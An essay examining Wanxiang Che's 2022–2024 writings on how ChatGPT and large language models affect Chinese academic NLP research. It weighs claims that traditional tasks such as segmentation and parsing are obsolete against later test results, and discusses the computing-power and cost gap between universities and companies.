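# Wanxiang Che on what ChatGPT means for Chinese academic NLP research

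## Who Wanxiang Che is and what he has written about ChatGPT

Wanxiang Che (车万翔) is a professor at Harbin Institute of Technology, a university in northeastern China. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the study and building of computer systems that handle human language. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could translate, draft text, write code and hold a conversation without a separate program for each task. About three months later, in *ChatGPT 调研报告* ("ChatGPT Research Report"), Che, Muyun Yang and colleagues (车, 杨 et al., 2023) argued that such general models had made much task-by-task research unnecessary, and that companies' computing power and user data put universities at a disadvantage. They also proposed other problems for academics to work on.

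Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the arrival of large language models, which are very large neural networks that learn to predict text and can then do many language tasks on request. NLP had helped invent the technology, but its growth still shocked many researchers in the field. Che had less reason for surprise than most, since he had predicted the general direction in print in April 2022. He also had more to lose, because he had spent much of his career on the tasks that he and his colleagues wrote off.

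### A career in language analysis

Wanxiang Che earned his bachelor's degree at Harbin Institute of Technology in 2002 and his doctorate in 2008, and rose through the ranks to professor there, according to *Wanxiang Che*, his page on the website of the university's language research centre. He was also a visiting associate professor in Stanford University's NLP group and interned at Microsoft's and IBM's research laboratories in China.

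Harbin Institute of Technology now also lists him as deputy dean of its Institute of Artificial Intelligence. He sits on the council of the Chinese Information Processing Society of China and is deputy director and secretary-general of its committee on computational linguistics. He is also secretary-general of the Asia-Pacific chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main international society. He was a programme co-chair of the ACL's 2025 conference, helping to oversee the choice of papers, and his entry in dblp, a large computer science bibliography (*Wanxiang Che*), lists him first among the four editors of the proceedings. When Che calls a line of research finished, he is therefore speaking as someone who helps run the institutions that publish it.

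His earlier work was mostly on what people now call traditional NLP tasks. Word segmentation comes first, because Chinese writing puts no spaces between words. It splits the sentence 我太喜欢ChatGPT了 ("I really like ChatGPT") into 我 / 太 / 喜欢 / ChatGPT / 了. Part-of-speech tagging then marks 我 ("I") as a pronoun and 喜欢 ("like") as a verb, and parsing identifies the grammatical relations between words, for instance that "I" is the subject of "like". Researchers long used these analyses as steps inside larger systems, such as translation programs.

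The Language Technology Platform (LTP) is a toolkit that runs these analyses on Chinese text. Harbin Institute of Technology credits it to Che, and reports that more than 600 organisations have shared it and that Baidu and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, have licences. Che also competed in the shared tasks of CoNLL, a yearly conference at which teams build competing systems for the same problem. The field used such contests to measure its progress. He came second of 19 in 2008 and first of 21 in 2009 in tasks on analysing the grammar and meaning of sentences. In 2018 he beat 26 other teams at parsing raw text in many languages, and he won again in 2019.

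### From labelled examples to written prompts

Each of those contests rewarded a system built for a particular task, and for years most NLP research also focused on such systems. Sentiment analysis, or judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, is a simple example of what changed.

Under the older method, people label many sentences by hand. Researchers then take a model that has already learned from general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on this smaller labeled set until it returns the right label. This produces a task-specific model that is good at sentiment and of little use for anything else. A different task needs new labels and another round of training.

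GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, can classify the sentiment of a sentence without being trained on labelled sentences or having its parameters changed. In an example from Che and colleagues, the user types "I really like ChatGPT, the sentiment of this sentence is" followed by a blank, and the model fills in "positive". The results improve if the user includes one or more solved examples in the prompt, an effect known as in-context learning.

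Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Meet NLP*, a survey that Che co-signed, write the difference in symbols:

- Prompting alone: P = Prompt(I)
- Prompting with examples: P = Prompt(E, I)
- Fine-tuning: M̂ = Fine-tune(M | D)

I is the input, P the output, E the solved examples, M the original model, D the labelled training data and M̂ the trained model. Only fine-tuning produces a new model; prompting uses the same model for every task and specifies the task in the wording of the request. The survey puts the training cost at zero for prompting, more than $1,000 for fine-tuning a whole model, and between $10 and $1,000 for methods that adjust only a small set of parameters.

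In the technical chapter of the 2023 report, Weinan Zhang and five colleagues trace the idea back before GPT-3, to GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2's predecessor learned the probability of an output given an input, p(output | input), and needed fine-tuning for each task. OpenAI's researchers added the task itself as a second condition, p(output | input, task). With the task specified this way, one model can in principle handle different tasks, provided it is large enough and has learned enough.

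That learning happens during pretraining, the first and most expensive stage. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it, so nobody has to annotate the text. It stores what it learns about grammar and the world in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

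A pretrained model continues text, but does not necessarily do what a user asks. Instruction tuning partly fixes this by fine-tuning the model on many written instructions with good answers. Given enough kinds of instruction, a large model can also handle kinds it was not trained on. Zhang and his colleagues include word segmentation, a task with its own research literature, among their sample instructions. Their request to segment "I really like ChatGPT!" into words is listed between a request for a translation and a request for a poem about spring.

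Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to give answers that people prefer. The developers sample several answers to the same prompt, and human raters pick the better answer in each pair. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty that keeps it from over-optimizing for the score.

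### The texts, from 2022 to 2024

Che's interests were moving toward pretrained models well before ChatGPT. Up to 2018, the talks listed on his Harbin Institute of Technology page are mostly about language analysis, including a review of parsing in Yantai in October 2016 and a tutorial called "Deep Learning in Lexical Analysis and Parsing" in Taipei on 27 November 2017. On 12 October 2019, he asked a student workshop in Dunhuang, "What is the core competency of an NLPer?" Six days later, in Kunming, he gave a tutorial called "Pre-training Models: A New Paradigm for NLP", and he lectured online under the same title in December 2020. The last talk listed, at a summer school in Beijing on 22 July 2021, was also about pretrained models.

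That list ends sixteen months before ChatGPT came out. Che's main texts on large language models all have co-authors, which limits how much of the argument anyone can credit to him personally.

On 8 April 2022, the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE published *自然语言处理新范式* ("New Paradigm of Natural Language Processing"), an essay by Che and Ting Liu (刘挺), who is now a vice-president of the university. Che and Liu (2022) wrote that pretrained models such as GPT and Google's BERT had improved results on almost all NLP tasks and had matched or passed human scores on some datasets. They expected the field, and perhaps all of artificial intelligence, to continue towards "homogenization", meaning the use of the same kind of model for more and more tasks, and "scale", meaning ever larger models trained on ever more data. They also expected later models to learn from images, sound, physical action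 and social interaction.

This was a good forecast of direction, but ChatGPT still surprised Che. In the opening chapter of the 2023 report, he and six colleagues recalled that careful evaluation of GPT-3 had found it still far from human level in deeper understanding, and wrote that only ChatGPT had thoroughly changed people's view of large models. They seem not to have expected this progress so soon.

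The 2023 report is dated 6 March 2023 and bears the name of Harbin's NLP institute. It runs to 84 pages before the references and combines explanation, argument and small tests that the writers ran by hand. The title page marks it for internal reference only, but a copy is publicly available on a personal website. In the same year, Che and a much larger group co-wrote a position survey, part literature review and part argument, in the Chinese journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis*.

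*Large Language Models Meet NLP* followed in May 2024, with a revised version in August 2025 in the layout of the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science*. It is a literature survey organized by task. Libo Qin of Central South University in Changsha is the first of its nine authors, and Che is the corresponding author, responsible for dealing with the journal and readers. One of the survey's three questions is "Have traditional NLP tasks already been solved with LLMs?" Che had put his name to a fairly blunt answer fourteen months earlier, but he and his co-authors still treated the question as one that needed a survey.

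### Who wrote what in the 2023 report

That blunt answer comes from the report's seventh and last chapter, on the future of NLP. Che wrote it with Ming Liu (刘铭), another Harbin professor, who works on NLP and on systems that combine text with images and sound. The chapter opens with the claims about traditional tasks and the advantage of companies, then lists directions for research. It is the most reliable guide in the report to Che's own opinions. Its closing pages repeat the 2022 article's forecast of homogenisation and scale, along with the step from text to the senses, the physical world and society. Ming Liu was not an author of that article, so this part very probably came from Che.

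Che wrote the opening chapter, on the background and importance of ChatGPT, with Muyun Yang, Weinan Zhang, Yanyan Zhao, Xiaocheng Feng, Chengjie Sun and Jiapeng Li, and there is no indication in it of who wrote which paragraphs. He did not write any of the next five chapters, which cover algorithms, training and deployment, datasets, evaluation and rival systems. He edited the whole report, so he presumably agreed with most of it, but those five chapters are primarily evidence of his colleagues' views.

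This matters for the hand-run tests, which come from both kinds of chapter. The opening chapter has a set from 24 February 2023 that illustrates ChatGPT's weaknesses. In one test, ChatGPT was asked how Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, pulled up a willow tree by the roots. The feat belongs to a brawny monk in a different novel, but ChatGPT invented a scene in which she does it with the help of friends. Asked who had won the World Cup in Qatar, which had ended two months before, it replied that the tournament had not yet taken place.

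Dianbo Sui and Cuiyun Gao wrote the chapter on rival systems, which compares ChatGPT with two other chatbots of the time, YouChat and Perplexity AI. On the sum (175 × 45 + 15) / 5, ChatGPT worked through the steps to the correct answer, 1,578, while YouChat gave 584 and Perplexity 787.5. A word problem from China's civil service examination asks for the smallest number of graduates that one department can receive if 65 are shared among seven departments and that one gets more than any other. Perplexity, which could search the web, gave the correct answer, 11, while ChatGPT gave 33. The comparison covers four kinds of question with one prompt for each, so it can show that a system failed once or that it can succeed, but not how often it does either.

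### Che's research since ChatGPT

Che seems to have followed his own advice. His papers in dblp since 2024 are mostly about large language models: how they reason, how they write code, and how to compress them to run on less hardware. None of his 2025 titles mentions word segmentation, tagging or syntactic parsing. He has kept one older interest, correcting grammatical errors in Chinese. He won a contest on the subject in 2016 and co-wrote another paper on it in September 2025.

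Harbin Institute of Technology's website gives two versions of the name of Che's research group. LA stands for 语言分析 ("language analysis") in the menu on Che's member page, *车万翔(LA)*, and for 语言智能体 ("language agents") in the menu on a doctoral student's page, *胡景雯(DT)*. Neither menu is dated, but "language agents" is presumably the newer name.

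## The case that general models replace task-specific ones

When Che and Liu forecast homogenization and scale in April 2022, researchers still fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model for most tasks. ChatGPT, released less than eight months later, used a single model for all of them.

### Halving periods and the year 2025

In the opening chapter of the 2023 report, Che and colleagues put this trend into a longer history of NLP with five periods:

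- expert knowledge on a small scale, 1950–1990
- shallow machine learning, 1990–2010
- deep learning (neural networks with many layers), 2010–2017
- pretrained language models, 2018–2023
- ChatGPT, 2023–?

They noticed that each period had lasted roughly half as long as the one before it: 40 years, 20, about 10, then 5. If that pattern held, ChatGPT-type methods would last two or three years. They guessed that something new would take over around 2025, and admitted that the guess was bold.

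The halving pattern is fun but poor evidence. The dates given for it make the deep learning period about 7 years long rather than 10, so the series is 40, 20, 7 and 5. Endless halving would also be absurd, because 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … never gets past 80, so every future period in the history of NLP would have to fit in before 2030. If ChatGPT-type methods started in 2023 and had a period of two and a half years, they would have ended in mid-2025 and their successor in autumn 2026.

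The number of periods also varies by author. In *从范式嬗变看语言学与人工智能的融合路径* ("Rethinking the Integration of Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence Through Paradigm Shifts"), Weidong Zhan (2026), a computational linguist and professor in Peking University's Chinese department, divides the same decades into only three: hand-written rules, statistics and neural networks. His last period includes deep learning, pretrained models and ChatGPT, so his division doesn't show the halving.

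Still, developers did begin to release reasoning models at about the right time, in late 2024. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, but much of the reward comes from reaching answers that a program can check, rather than from human preferences as in RLHF. Qin and colleagues call this reasoning "long chain-of-thought". The model tries several routes to a solution and revisits its intermediate results, whereas earlier prompting methods produced a single line of steps. Che co-wrote a 2025 survey of the subject whose title begins "Towards reasoning era".

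The guess about 2025 was roughly right on timing, but little of that is due to the halving rule. The change was also smaller than the one in 2018, when researchers stopped training a new network for each task. Reasoning models are still large pretrained language models that people instruct in ordinary language, and the new training only adds a stage at the end. The 2022 forecast of more homogenization and more scale has done better, since reasoning training made general models useful for even more kinds of work.

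### ChatGPT as a way to call up knowledge

Che and colleagues also had a theory of what ChatGPT had achieved. They called it a new generation of "knowledge representation and access", after databases and search engines. Their comparison runs roughly as follows:

| Where the knowledge is | Precision | How people get at it | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational database | High | SQL, a formal query language | Low |
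| Internet | Medium | Keywords | Medium |
| Large language model | Low | Ordinary language | High |

A database of football results always returns the right winner, but the user has to know how to write the query. ChatGPT accepts questions in the user's own words, but in February 2023 it wrongly said that the World Cup in Qatar had not yet taken place. Each step in the table is less precise but more natural to use.

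On this account, language models had stored knowledge in their parameters since 2018, and ChatGPT let people retrieve it by asking. This helps explain why the older tasks became less important. A Chinese search engine has to match keywords in text without spaces, so its developers can use a word segmenter. A chatbot's developers don't need one, because the model takes in the whole question.

The theory describes ChatGPT's appeal well, but the three methods have not replaced one another in turn. ChatGPT's low precision has been a good reason to keep the older methods, and people still use databases wherever an exact answer matters. Che and colleagues themselves expected search engines and chatbots to merge, with the search engine supplying evidence and recent facts. YouChat and Perplexity AI already worked that way at the time.

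### What Che and Ming Liu claimed about research

In the last chapter of the report, Che and Ming Liu named two consequences for researchers besides the advantage of companies.

They began with traditional tasks, writing that word segmentation, part-of-speech tagging and parsing no longer need dedicated research because large language models already contain the information these tasks can provide. They cited no experiment for this. The reasoning works best for tasks that were only ever steps towards something else. If researchers parsed sentences to improve a translation program, and the program now translates better without a parser, they no longer have that reason to work on parsing. But the model may still be unable to write out an accurate parse when asked, and some people want the parses themselves, such as a linguist counting grammatical constructions in a million sentences.

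They also claimed that scholars who specialize in one task may have much less left to do. ChatGPT treats every task as producing an output text from an input text, so a single model can do the tasks that researchers have already defined and also handle new ones.

The opening chapter describes a small test that supports this. Over 96% of the instructions used to tune InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, were in English. The rest were in a few other languages, not including Serbian, yet ChatGPT translated Serbian correctly. A small model fine-tuned for particular language pairs could hardly do that. But ChatGPT had very probably seen Serbian during pretraining, so the test shows that an ability to follow instructions carries over to another language, not that the model can translate a language it has never seen.

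### Poisoning a poisonous snake

A test in the chapter on rival systems seems to count against the report's last chapter. Sui and Gao asked three chatbots to segment the sentence 用毒毒毒蛇毒蛇会被毒毒死吗, which means roughly "If you use poison to poison a poisonous snake, will the snake be poisoned to death by the poison?" The character 毒 can be the noun "poison", the verb "to poison" or the first half of 毒蛇, "poisonous snake". A correct segmentation begins 用 / 毒 / 毒 / 毒蛇, with the noun and the verb separated.

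ChatGPT gave 用 / 毒毒 / 毒蛇 and made the same mistake near the end. YouChat ignored the instruction and discussed whether snakes can die of their own venom. Perplexity AI reworded the sentence before segmenting it. Sui and Gao concluded that no system could yet segment the sentence correctly.

This is one trick sentence, and they didn't test it on a trained segmenter such as LTP, which might have failed too. But it shows that a model can write fluently about poisonous snakes without being able to mark where words begin and end.

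Later models have improved on this. *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large language model correctly divides a run of identical characters. In another example, the same characters can mean that ping-pong balls are up for auction or that ping-pong bats have sold, because 拍 belongs either to 拍卖 ("auction") or to 球拍 ("bat"). The model picked the right reading for both a charity gala and a shop.

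They also measured segmentation on four standard Chinese datasets, using the F-measure, which combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that it found. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small Chinese open-weight model, scored 84.2 and 86.7 on the two datasets in simplified Chinese, where the best earlier methods had reached 82.9 and 81.6. GPT-4 scored only 75.0 and 76.3. But all the earlier methods, like the prompted models, learned without labelled examples, so the comparison leaves out supervised segmenters, the kind Che spent years building. Both models are also now old.

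Zhang and colleagues agree with Che and Ming Liu that large language models no longer depend on word segmentation. They want to keep the task as a test of comprehension at the end of the process, instead of a preparatory step at the start, because nobody can divide an ambiguous sentence correctly without understanding it.

In the opening chapter of the report, Che and colleagues conceded more directly that a fine-tuned small model may still be the better choice for labelling tasks that need neither text generation nor extra knowledge, if there is enough training data. They were considering both accuracy and the cost of running a large model. Word segmentation and tagging are almost perfect examples of such tasks.

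Che signed both chapters, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because choosing a tool is different from choosing a research topic. A small segmenter can be the best tool for the job and still leave researchers little to discover. But the concession weakens the reason given in the last chapter. If small models are still better at segmentation, researchers can't drop it on the ground that large models have taken it over. They have to argue that existing segmenters are good enough, or that few people still need them. Both are plausible, but the chapter gives no argument for either.

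### A survey's answer

Qin and colleagues ask more broadly whether large language models have solved traditional NLP tasks. They sort the literature into prompting, which leaves a model's parameters frozen, and tuning, which changes some or all of them. In their ratings, tuning the whole model gives the best accuracy on data like its training data and the worst results on unfamiliar data. Prompting without examples shows the opposite pattern, while prompting with examples and tuning a small set of parameters both fall in between. The researchers compiled these ratings from three earlier papers and expressed them as plus signs, which rank the methods without showing how large the differences are.

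Results vary by task. Without fine-tuning, general models do well at writing code and at summarization, where GPT-3's summaries cast doubt on the need for fine-tuning. In translation, they handle long sentences better and need less parallel text, but languages with little data are still difficult. In sentiment analysis, results depend on how many labelled examples are available. In software engineering, large models have the advantage when examples are scarce, but have limitations compared with fine-tuned small models when examples are plentiful. In dialogue, researchers tuned a version of Meta's open-weight LLaMA to track what a user wants and got results comparable to ChatGPT's.

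Information extraction, or pulling names, relations and events out of a text, suits language models less well because the task is to label words and the models produce free text. Researchers have dealt with this by showing the model similar examples or asking for the output as computer code. Another method improves the recognition of names by giving the model syntactic information. This slightly weakens Che and Ming Liu's claim, because a model that could make full use of the grammar it already contains shouldn't benefit from being told it.

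Overall, the answer is "not quite". Qin and colleagues conclude that large language models offer a single approach to many tasks, still lag somewhat behind smaller supervised models, and improve substantially with fine-tuning. Che is a co-author, and this verdict is more cautious than his earlier one with Ming Liu.

A literature survey like this is good at showing what people have tried and where they ran into trouble, but much worse at measuring a performance gap. The studies used different models and datasets, nobody reran them under the same conditions, and the survey gives no figure for its conclusion that large models lag behind. Many of the studies also tested older models, ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. Most importantly, the survey's eight tasks do not include segmentation, tagging or parsing. It therefore offers evidence about what will happen to single-task researchers, but almost none about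 the tasks that Che and Ming Liu had declared finished.

### Parsing in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have tested those tasks directly. For each word in a sentence, a dependency parser picks the word it depends on and a label for the relation, such as "subject". The usual score is the percentage of words for which the parser gets both right.

Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, tested two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on parsing 2,077 English sentences. The models scored 64.7 and 62.9 with instructions alone, and 72.4 and 73.2 with three parsed examples chosen to suit each sentence. Stanza, a supervised parser, scored 88.0. The best selection method picked examples with a similar pattern of parts of speech, which required a trained part-of-speech tagger. Neither model is among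 the strongest available, and Afridi and colleagues switched off gpt-oss's built-in reasoning, so these scores probably understate what prompting can do.

Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026), in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, asked stronger models for 14 grammatical features of each Arabic word and counted a word as correct only if all 14 were right. Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash got 48.4% of words right and GPT-5.2 got 39.9%, against 96.2% for a trained tagger. In a further test, ten well-chosen examples raised their scores by 37.8 and 46.5 points. The two models also came close to the dedicated systems in parsing.

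This is a large improvement, but the ten examples came from a pool of 15,000 sentences that people had already annotated. The method therefore still depends on the labelled data that a tagger needs, even though it skips the training.

Dedicated parsers also keep a lead in less-studied languages and dialects. In *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of parsed sentences in nine African languages, Stanza had the best overall score, and the prompted models had particular trouble with the labels. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (2026) reports that Gemini became competitive when given suitable examples, but a parser trained on a broad range of annotated Arabic was stronger and more consistent.

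The result changes when researchers fine-tune a general model instead of prompting it. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) fine-tuned general models that beat dedicated parsers in all 17 languages they tried. For Chinese, a version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 87.3, while two dedicated parsers scored 84.3 and 83.6. The tuned models first tag the parts of speech, then find which word each word depends on, and then label those dependencies. On English, these separate steps raised GPT-4o mini's score from 91.4 to 93.5, so the old division of grammatical analysis into stages was still useful.

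However, tuning made the models clearly worse at other tasks, so they are task-specific models built on a general one. Matsuda and colleagues also tried to include word segmentation, but accuracy fell well below that of ordinary tools, especially in Japanese.

I think this is good evidence for homogenization but weaker evidence for the end of research on traditional tasks. The same kind of model now gives the best parses in many languages, but only after someone has trained it to parse. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap for prompted models may be smaller now.

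### Linguistic knowledge as test material

Zhan accepts much of Che and Ming Liu's diagnosis. He argues that linguists have described thousands of small patterns but have never managed to assemble them into a working model of a whole language. Large language models achieved this by learning from enormous amounts of text which words occur in which contexts. He also reports that an older kind of labelling task has become easy. In a 2024 contest on Chinese descriptions of space, the six best teams all scored above 91 out of 100 on identifying the role of each expression.

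Zhan draws a different conclusion about what linguists should do. Models are better than people at learning patterns on the surface of a language, but people are still better at noticing regularities that the surface doesn't fully show. One of his examples is an accountant who turns round and opens the safe "behind him". "In front of him" would describe the same scene, because he has turned round. Zhan wants linguists to build such cases into test questions in ordinary language, which a model can answer without knowing grammatical terms. A linguist who really understands a pattern should be able to produce new examples of it on demand, a standard he calls "generative adequacy".

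His group at Peking University is building a test set of this kind for Chinese constructions. In October 2025 they gave eight leading models a sentence saying that Teacher Zhang had brought "us three people six books" and asked which statements were true. The only correct option was that he had brought six books for three people. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-4o also chose the option that he had brought two books for each person, which the sentence doesn't say.

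Zhan blames this on too much reasoning in models trained to reason. I doubt one question can show that. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, made the same mistake, and plenty of people would assume two books each.

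## Computing power, data and the gap between universities and companies

Che and Ming Liu gave one sentence of their chapter to the third consequence they named for researchers. They wrote that companies can innovate at the level of whole systems more easily than universities because industry has large amounts of computing power, user information and user feedback. They called this an "AI Matthew effect", after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. They expected the winner to take everything and academic NLP to be in even more trouble.

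The sentence doesn't explain why the lead would grow, since a company can start with more than its rivals without pulling further ahead. In the report's opening chapter, Che and colleagues gave a reason: ChatGPT could keep improving from real user feedback, in what they called a "positive cycle". A good chatbot attracts users, and the developers learn from their conversations where it fails and train a better version, which attracts more users. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, so OpenAI was far into this cycle before most rivals had a product. A university team that described an equally good model in a paper would have gained citations, but no users to provide that feedback.

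### Three different advantages

Computing power is the simplest of the three resources, because a university with a large enough grant can rent the same processors as a company. User information is presumably what people reveal by using a product, such as what they ask for and how they word it. User feedback is how they react to the answers, such as by approving one or asking again. A university would still lack user information and feedback even if it had enough computing power.

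A university could find substitutes for user feedback, though. The raters who compare answers in RLHF don't have to be customers, so a university can hire them. Che and colleagues described a method from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which a model judges which answers are harmless, replacing some human raters. Reasoning models can also train on problems with checkable answers, which requires no users. Companies' advantage in feedback is therefore probably smallest in mathematics and programming, and largest on questions only the user can judge, such as whether a long reply helped.

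### What it cost to train GPT-3

In the report's opening chapter, Che and colleagues wrote that one training run for GPT-3 would take 355 GPU-years and cost $4.6 million, using Nvidia's V100 chips and the cheapest cloud plan. A GPU is the type of processor that does most AI computing, and a GPU-year is the work one GPU does in a year. The figures are estimates from Lambda, an American company that rents out GPUs, rather than from OpenAI.

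If the work divides perfectly among the processors, the time is 355 years divided by their number:

| V100 processors | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 355 years |
| 8 | about 44 years |
| 64 | about 5½ years |
| 1,000 | about 4 months |
| 200,000 | about 16 hours |

The rental bill is $4.6 million in every row, or about $1.50 per processor per hour. Eight GPUs make one well-equipped server, which a university group could realistically own. But the group couldn't start training GPT-3 on it, because the model's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and eight V100s have at most 256 gigabytes of memory between them. The last row is the size of Colossus, a computing cluster that *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of the current scale. Colossus's chips are also much faster than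 V100s.

The $4.6 million covers one successful training run. It excludes failed attempts, engineers' salaries, data and the cost of running the service. Che and colleagues cited an estimate by Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland that ChatGPT cost around $100,000 a day to run with a million users. At that rate, the running costs would pass the training cost after 46 days. A university that wanted feedback from a million people would have to pay for the computing power to serve them.

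The recommended amount of training text has also grown, according to Wang and colleagues. Researchers at OpenAI recommended about 1.7 tokens per parameter in 2020, roughly what was used for GPT-3, while a 2022 study recommended 20. Training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so training a model of GPT-3's size on the later advice would take 355 × 20 / 1.7, or about 4,200 GPU-years. At the same rental price, that is $54 million. Newer chips do each calculation far more cheaply, so nobody would pay that much today, but the amount of computation a university needs to catch up has grown.

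### The risk of monopoly

Che and colleagues listed monopoly among the risks of ChatGPT. Developing such a system takes so much data, computing power and skilled labour that a few rich companies might end up controlling the technology. The researchers thought this could hurt competition and consumers, and slow the technology's development. They also worried about outages, because many applications already depended on ChatGPT, whose service was unstable, and in a monopoly all of them would stop working whenever ChatGPT did.

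They found some comfort in the number of companies investing and in researchers' work on reproducing ChatGPT and training such models more cheaply. They hoped that technical progress and open sharing would prevent a monopoly.

Che and colleagues were right to be hopeful about competition between companies. They wrote that Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and several other Chinese companies were already working on similar technology. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese companies had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025. Many of the Chinese models must have few users, so the count is weak evidence of market share, but "winner takes all" was too strong. The prediction that companies would pull ahead of universities has held up better. Fudan University in Shanghai, which had released a chatbot called MOSS, was the only university on Che and colleagues' list of Chinese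 developers.

### Shanghai, Japan and elsewhere

Qiu Xipeng, the head of the MOSS team, spoke at a forum for young scientists in Shanghai on 24 August 2023. In *Chinese Universities' LLM research is being held back*, JW Insights reported his view that the most advanced research on large language models would inevitably take place in companies. He Lianghua, a deputy dean of computer science at Tongji University, said that universities could hardly afford the necessary computing power and couldn't get the vast amounts of data required. Xie Enze, a researcher at Huawei, agreed that only a handful of large companies had the resources.

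The people making these statements have an interest in the matter, since a dean who says computing is scarce may also want a bigger budget. But Qiu had built a chatbot at a university, and Xie had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties of academics. Qiu also saw some advantages in being at a university. He thought academics could take a longer view because they don't have to make a profit, while many Chinese companies' research centres would come under financial pressure within a few years.

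American researchers described a similar gap to Quanta Magazine. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, said that ChatGPT had revealed "a huge gap between OpenAI and everybody else". He compared large models to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as huge and expensive things that a field has to build to advance. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that whole types of research had become uninteresting or impractical for academics. One of Ray Mooney's graduate students at the University of Texas considered dropping out because the most important work might be in industry, and Mooney wasn't sure that the student was wrong.

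Two of the interviews complicate Che and Ming Liu's account. Vukosi Marivate, of the University of Pretoria in South Africa, thought the barrier to entry had become both lower and higher. People understand so little about these models that a researcher can learn a lot by probing them, without knowing the architecture in detail, but the probing takes a great deal of computing power. Researchers in companies had more computing power, but they could lose their freedom too. Nazneen Rajani, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, recalled that soon after ChatGPT came out, her manager told her the company had dismissed some of its researchers and expected the rest to work on training large models. Until then they had mostly chosen their own subjects.

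Japan's NLP society held an emergency panel, "Will ChatGPT end natural language processing?", at its annual meeting on 14 March 2023. This was eight days after the date on the Harbin report and five months before the Shanghai forum. In the panel's slides, Sadao Kurohashi of Kyoto University answered yes for the old kind of NLP, including parsing, summarization and translation. He thought a new kind would begin, though it might no longer be called NLP. His view closely resembles that of Che and Ming Liu, but there is no sign that either side had read the other.

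Kurohashi proposed that Japan build a fully open large language model, trained on plenty of good Japanese text. He argued that ChatGPT had been trained on far too little Japanese, and also mentioned Japanese culture and economic security. One of his slides came from a government-linked study based on interviews with dozens of AI researchers in Japan. According to the study, the research would need tens of thousands of GPUs, companies rarely share their data, and much of the know-how never appears in papers. The study also reported that academia would struggle to do this research alone, as would any single Japanese company.

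Che and Ming Liu contrasted industry with academia, but in Japan in 2023 most companies faced the same shortage of computing power as the universities. So the shortage was not particular to China, and neither was the worry about depending on an American product. China differed in having several internet companies large enough to compete, which makes the contrast between companies and universities sharper there. It also faced US restrictions on exports of advanced chips, an obstacle that money couldn't remove. Wang and colleagues put the supply of chips first among the problems facing Chinese computing.

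### $2,400 a day

In 2023 the argument was mostly about the cost of training a model. By late 2026 the cost of using models for research had created a second gap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Fortune (2026) had reported a median of just over $600 a day for mid-August, so if the two figures measure the same thing, use roughly quadrupled in a few months. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

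Eight researchers who each spend $2,400 a day would spend $4.6 million in 240 working days, which is what training GPT-3 cost in Che and colleagues' example. Unlike OpenAI, a university pays list prices for OpenAI's models. A professor who wanted to work this way with ten doctoral students would need $24,000 a day for the students alone. This is an example of the Matthew effect, because OpenAI's researchers use these agents to build the next models.

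### What open weights give a university

Open sharing has gone better than Che and colleagues could have expected in 2023. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached their scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

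Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. But the lag hasn't shrunk steadily. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Companies may also have had stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

A university that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, fine-tune it for a particular purpose and examine what happens inside it. It can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. None of this was possible with ChatGPT in 2023. But Moonshot, Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek are all companies, so a three-month lag between open and closed models does not show how far universities are behind industry.

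Using the largest models is also expensive. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 16 times as many as GPT-3. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, more than two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each can hold. A group can instead pay Moonshot to run the model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $10 per million tokens of output, half that of Claude Opus 5.5, but the group is then a customer again and loses some of the benefit of open weights.

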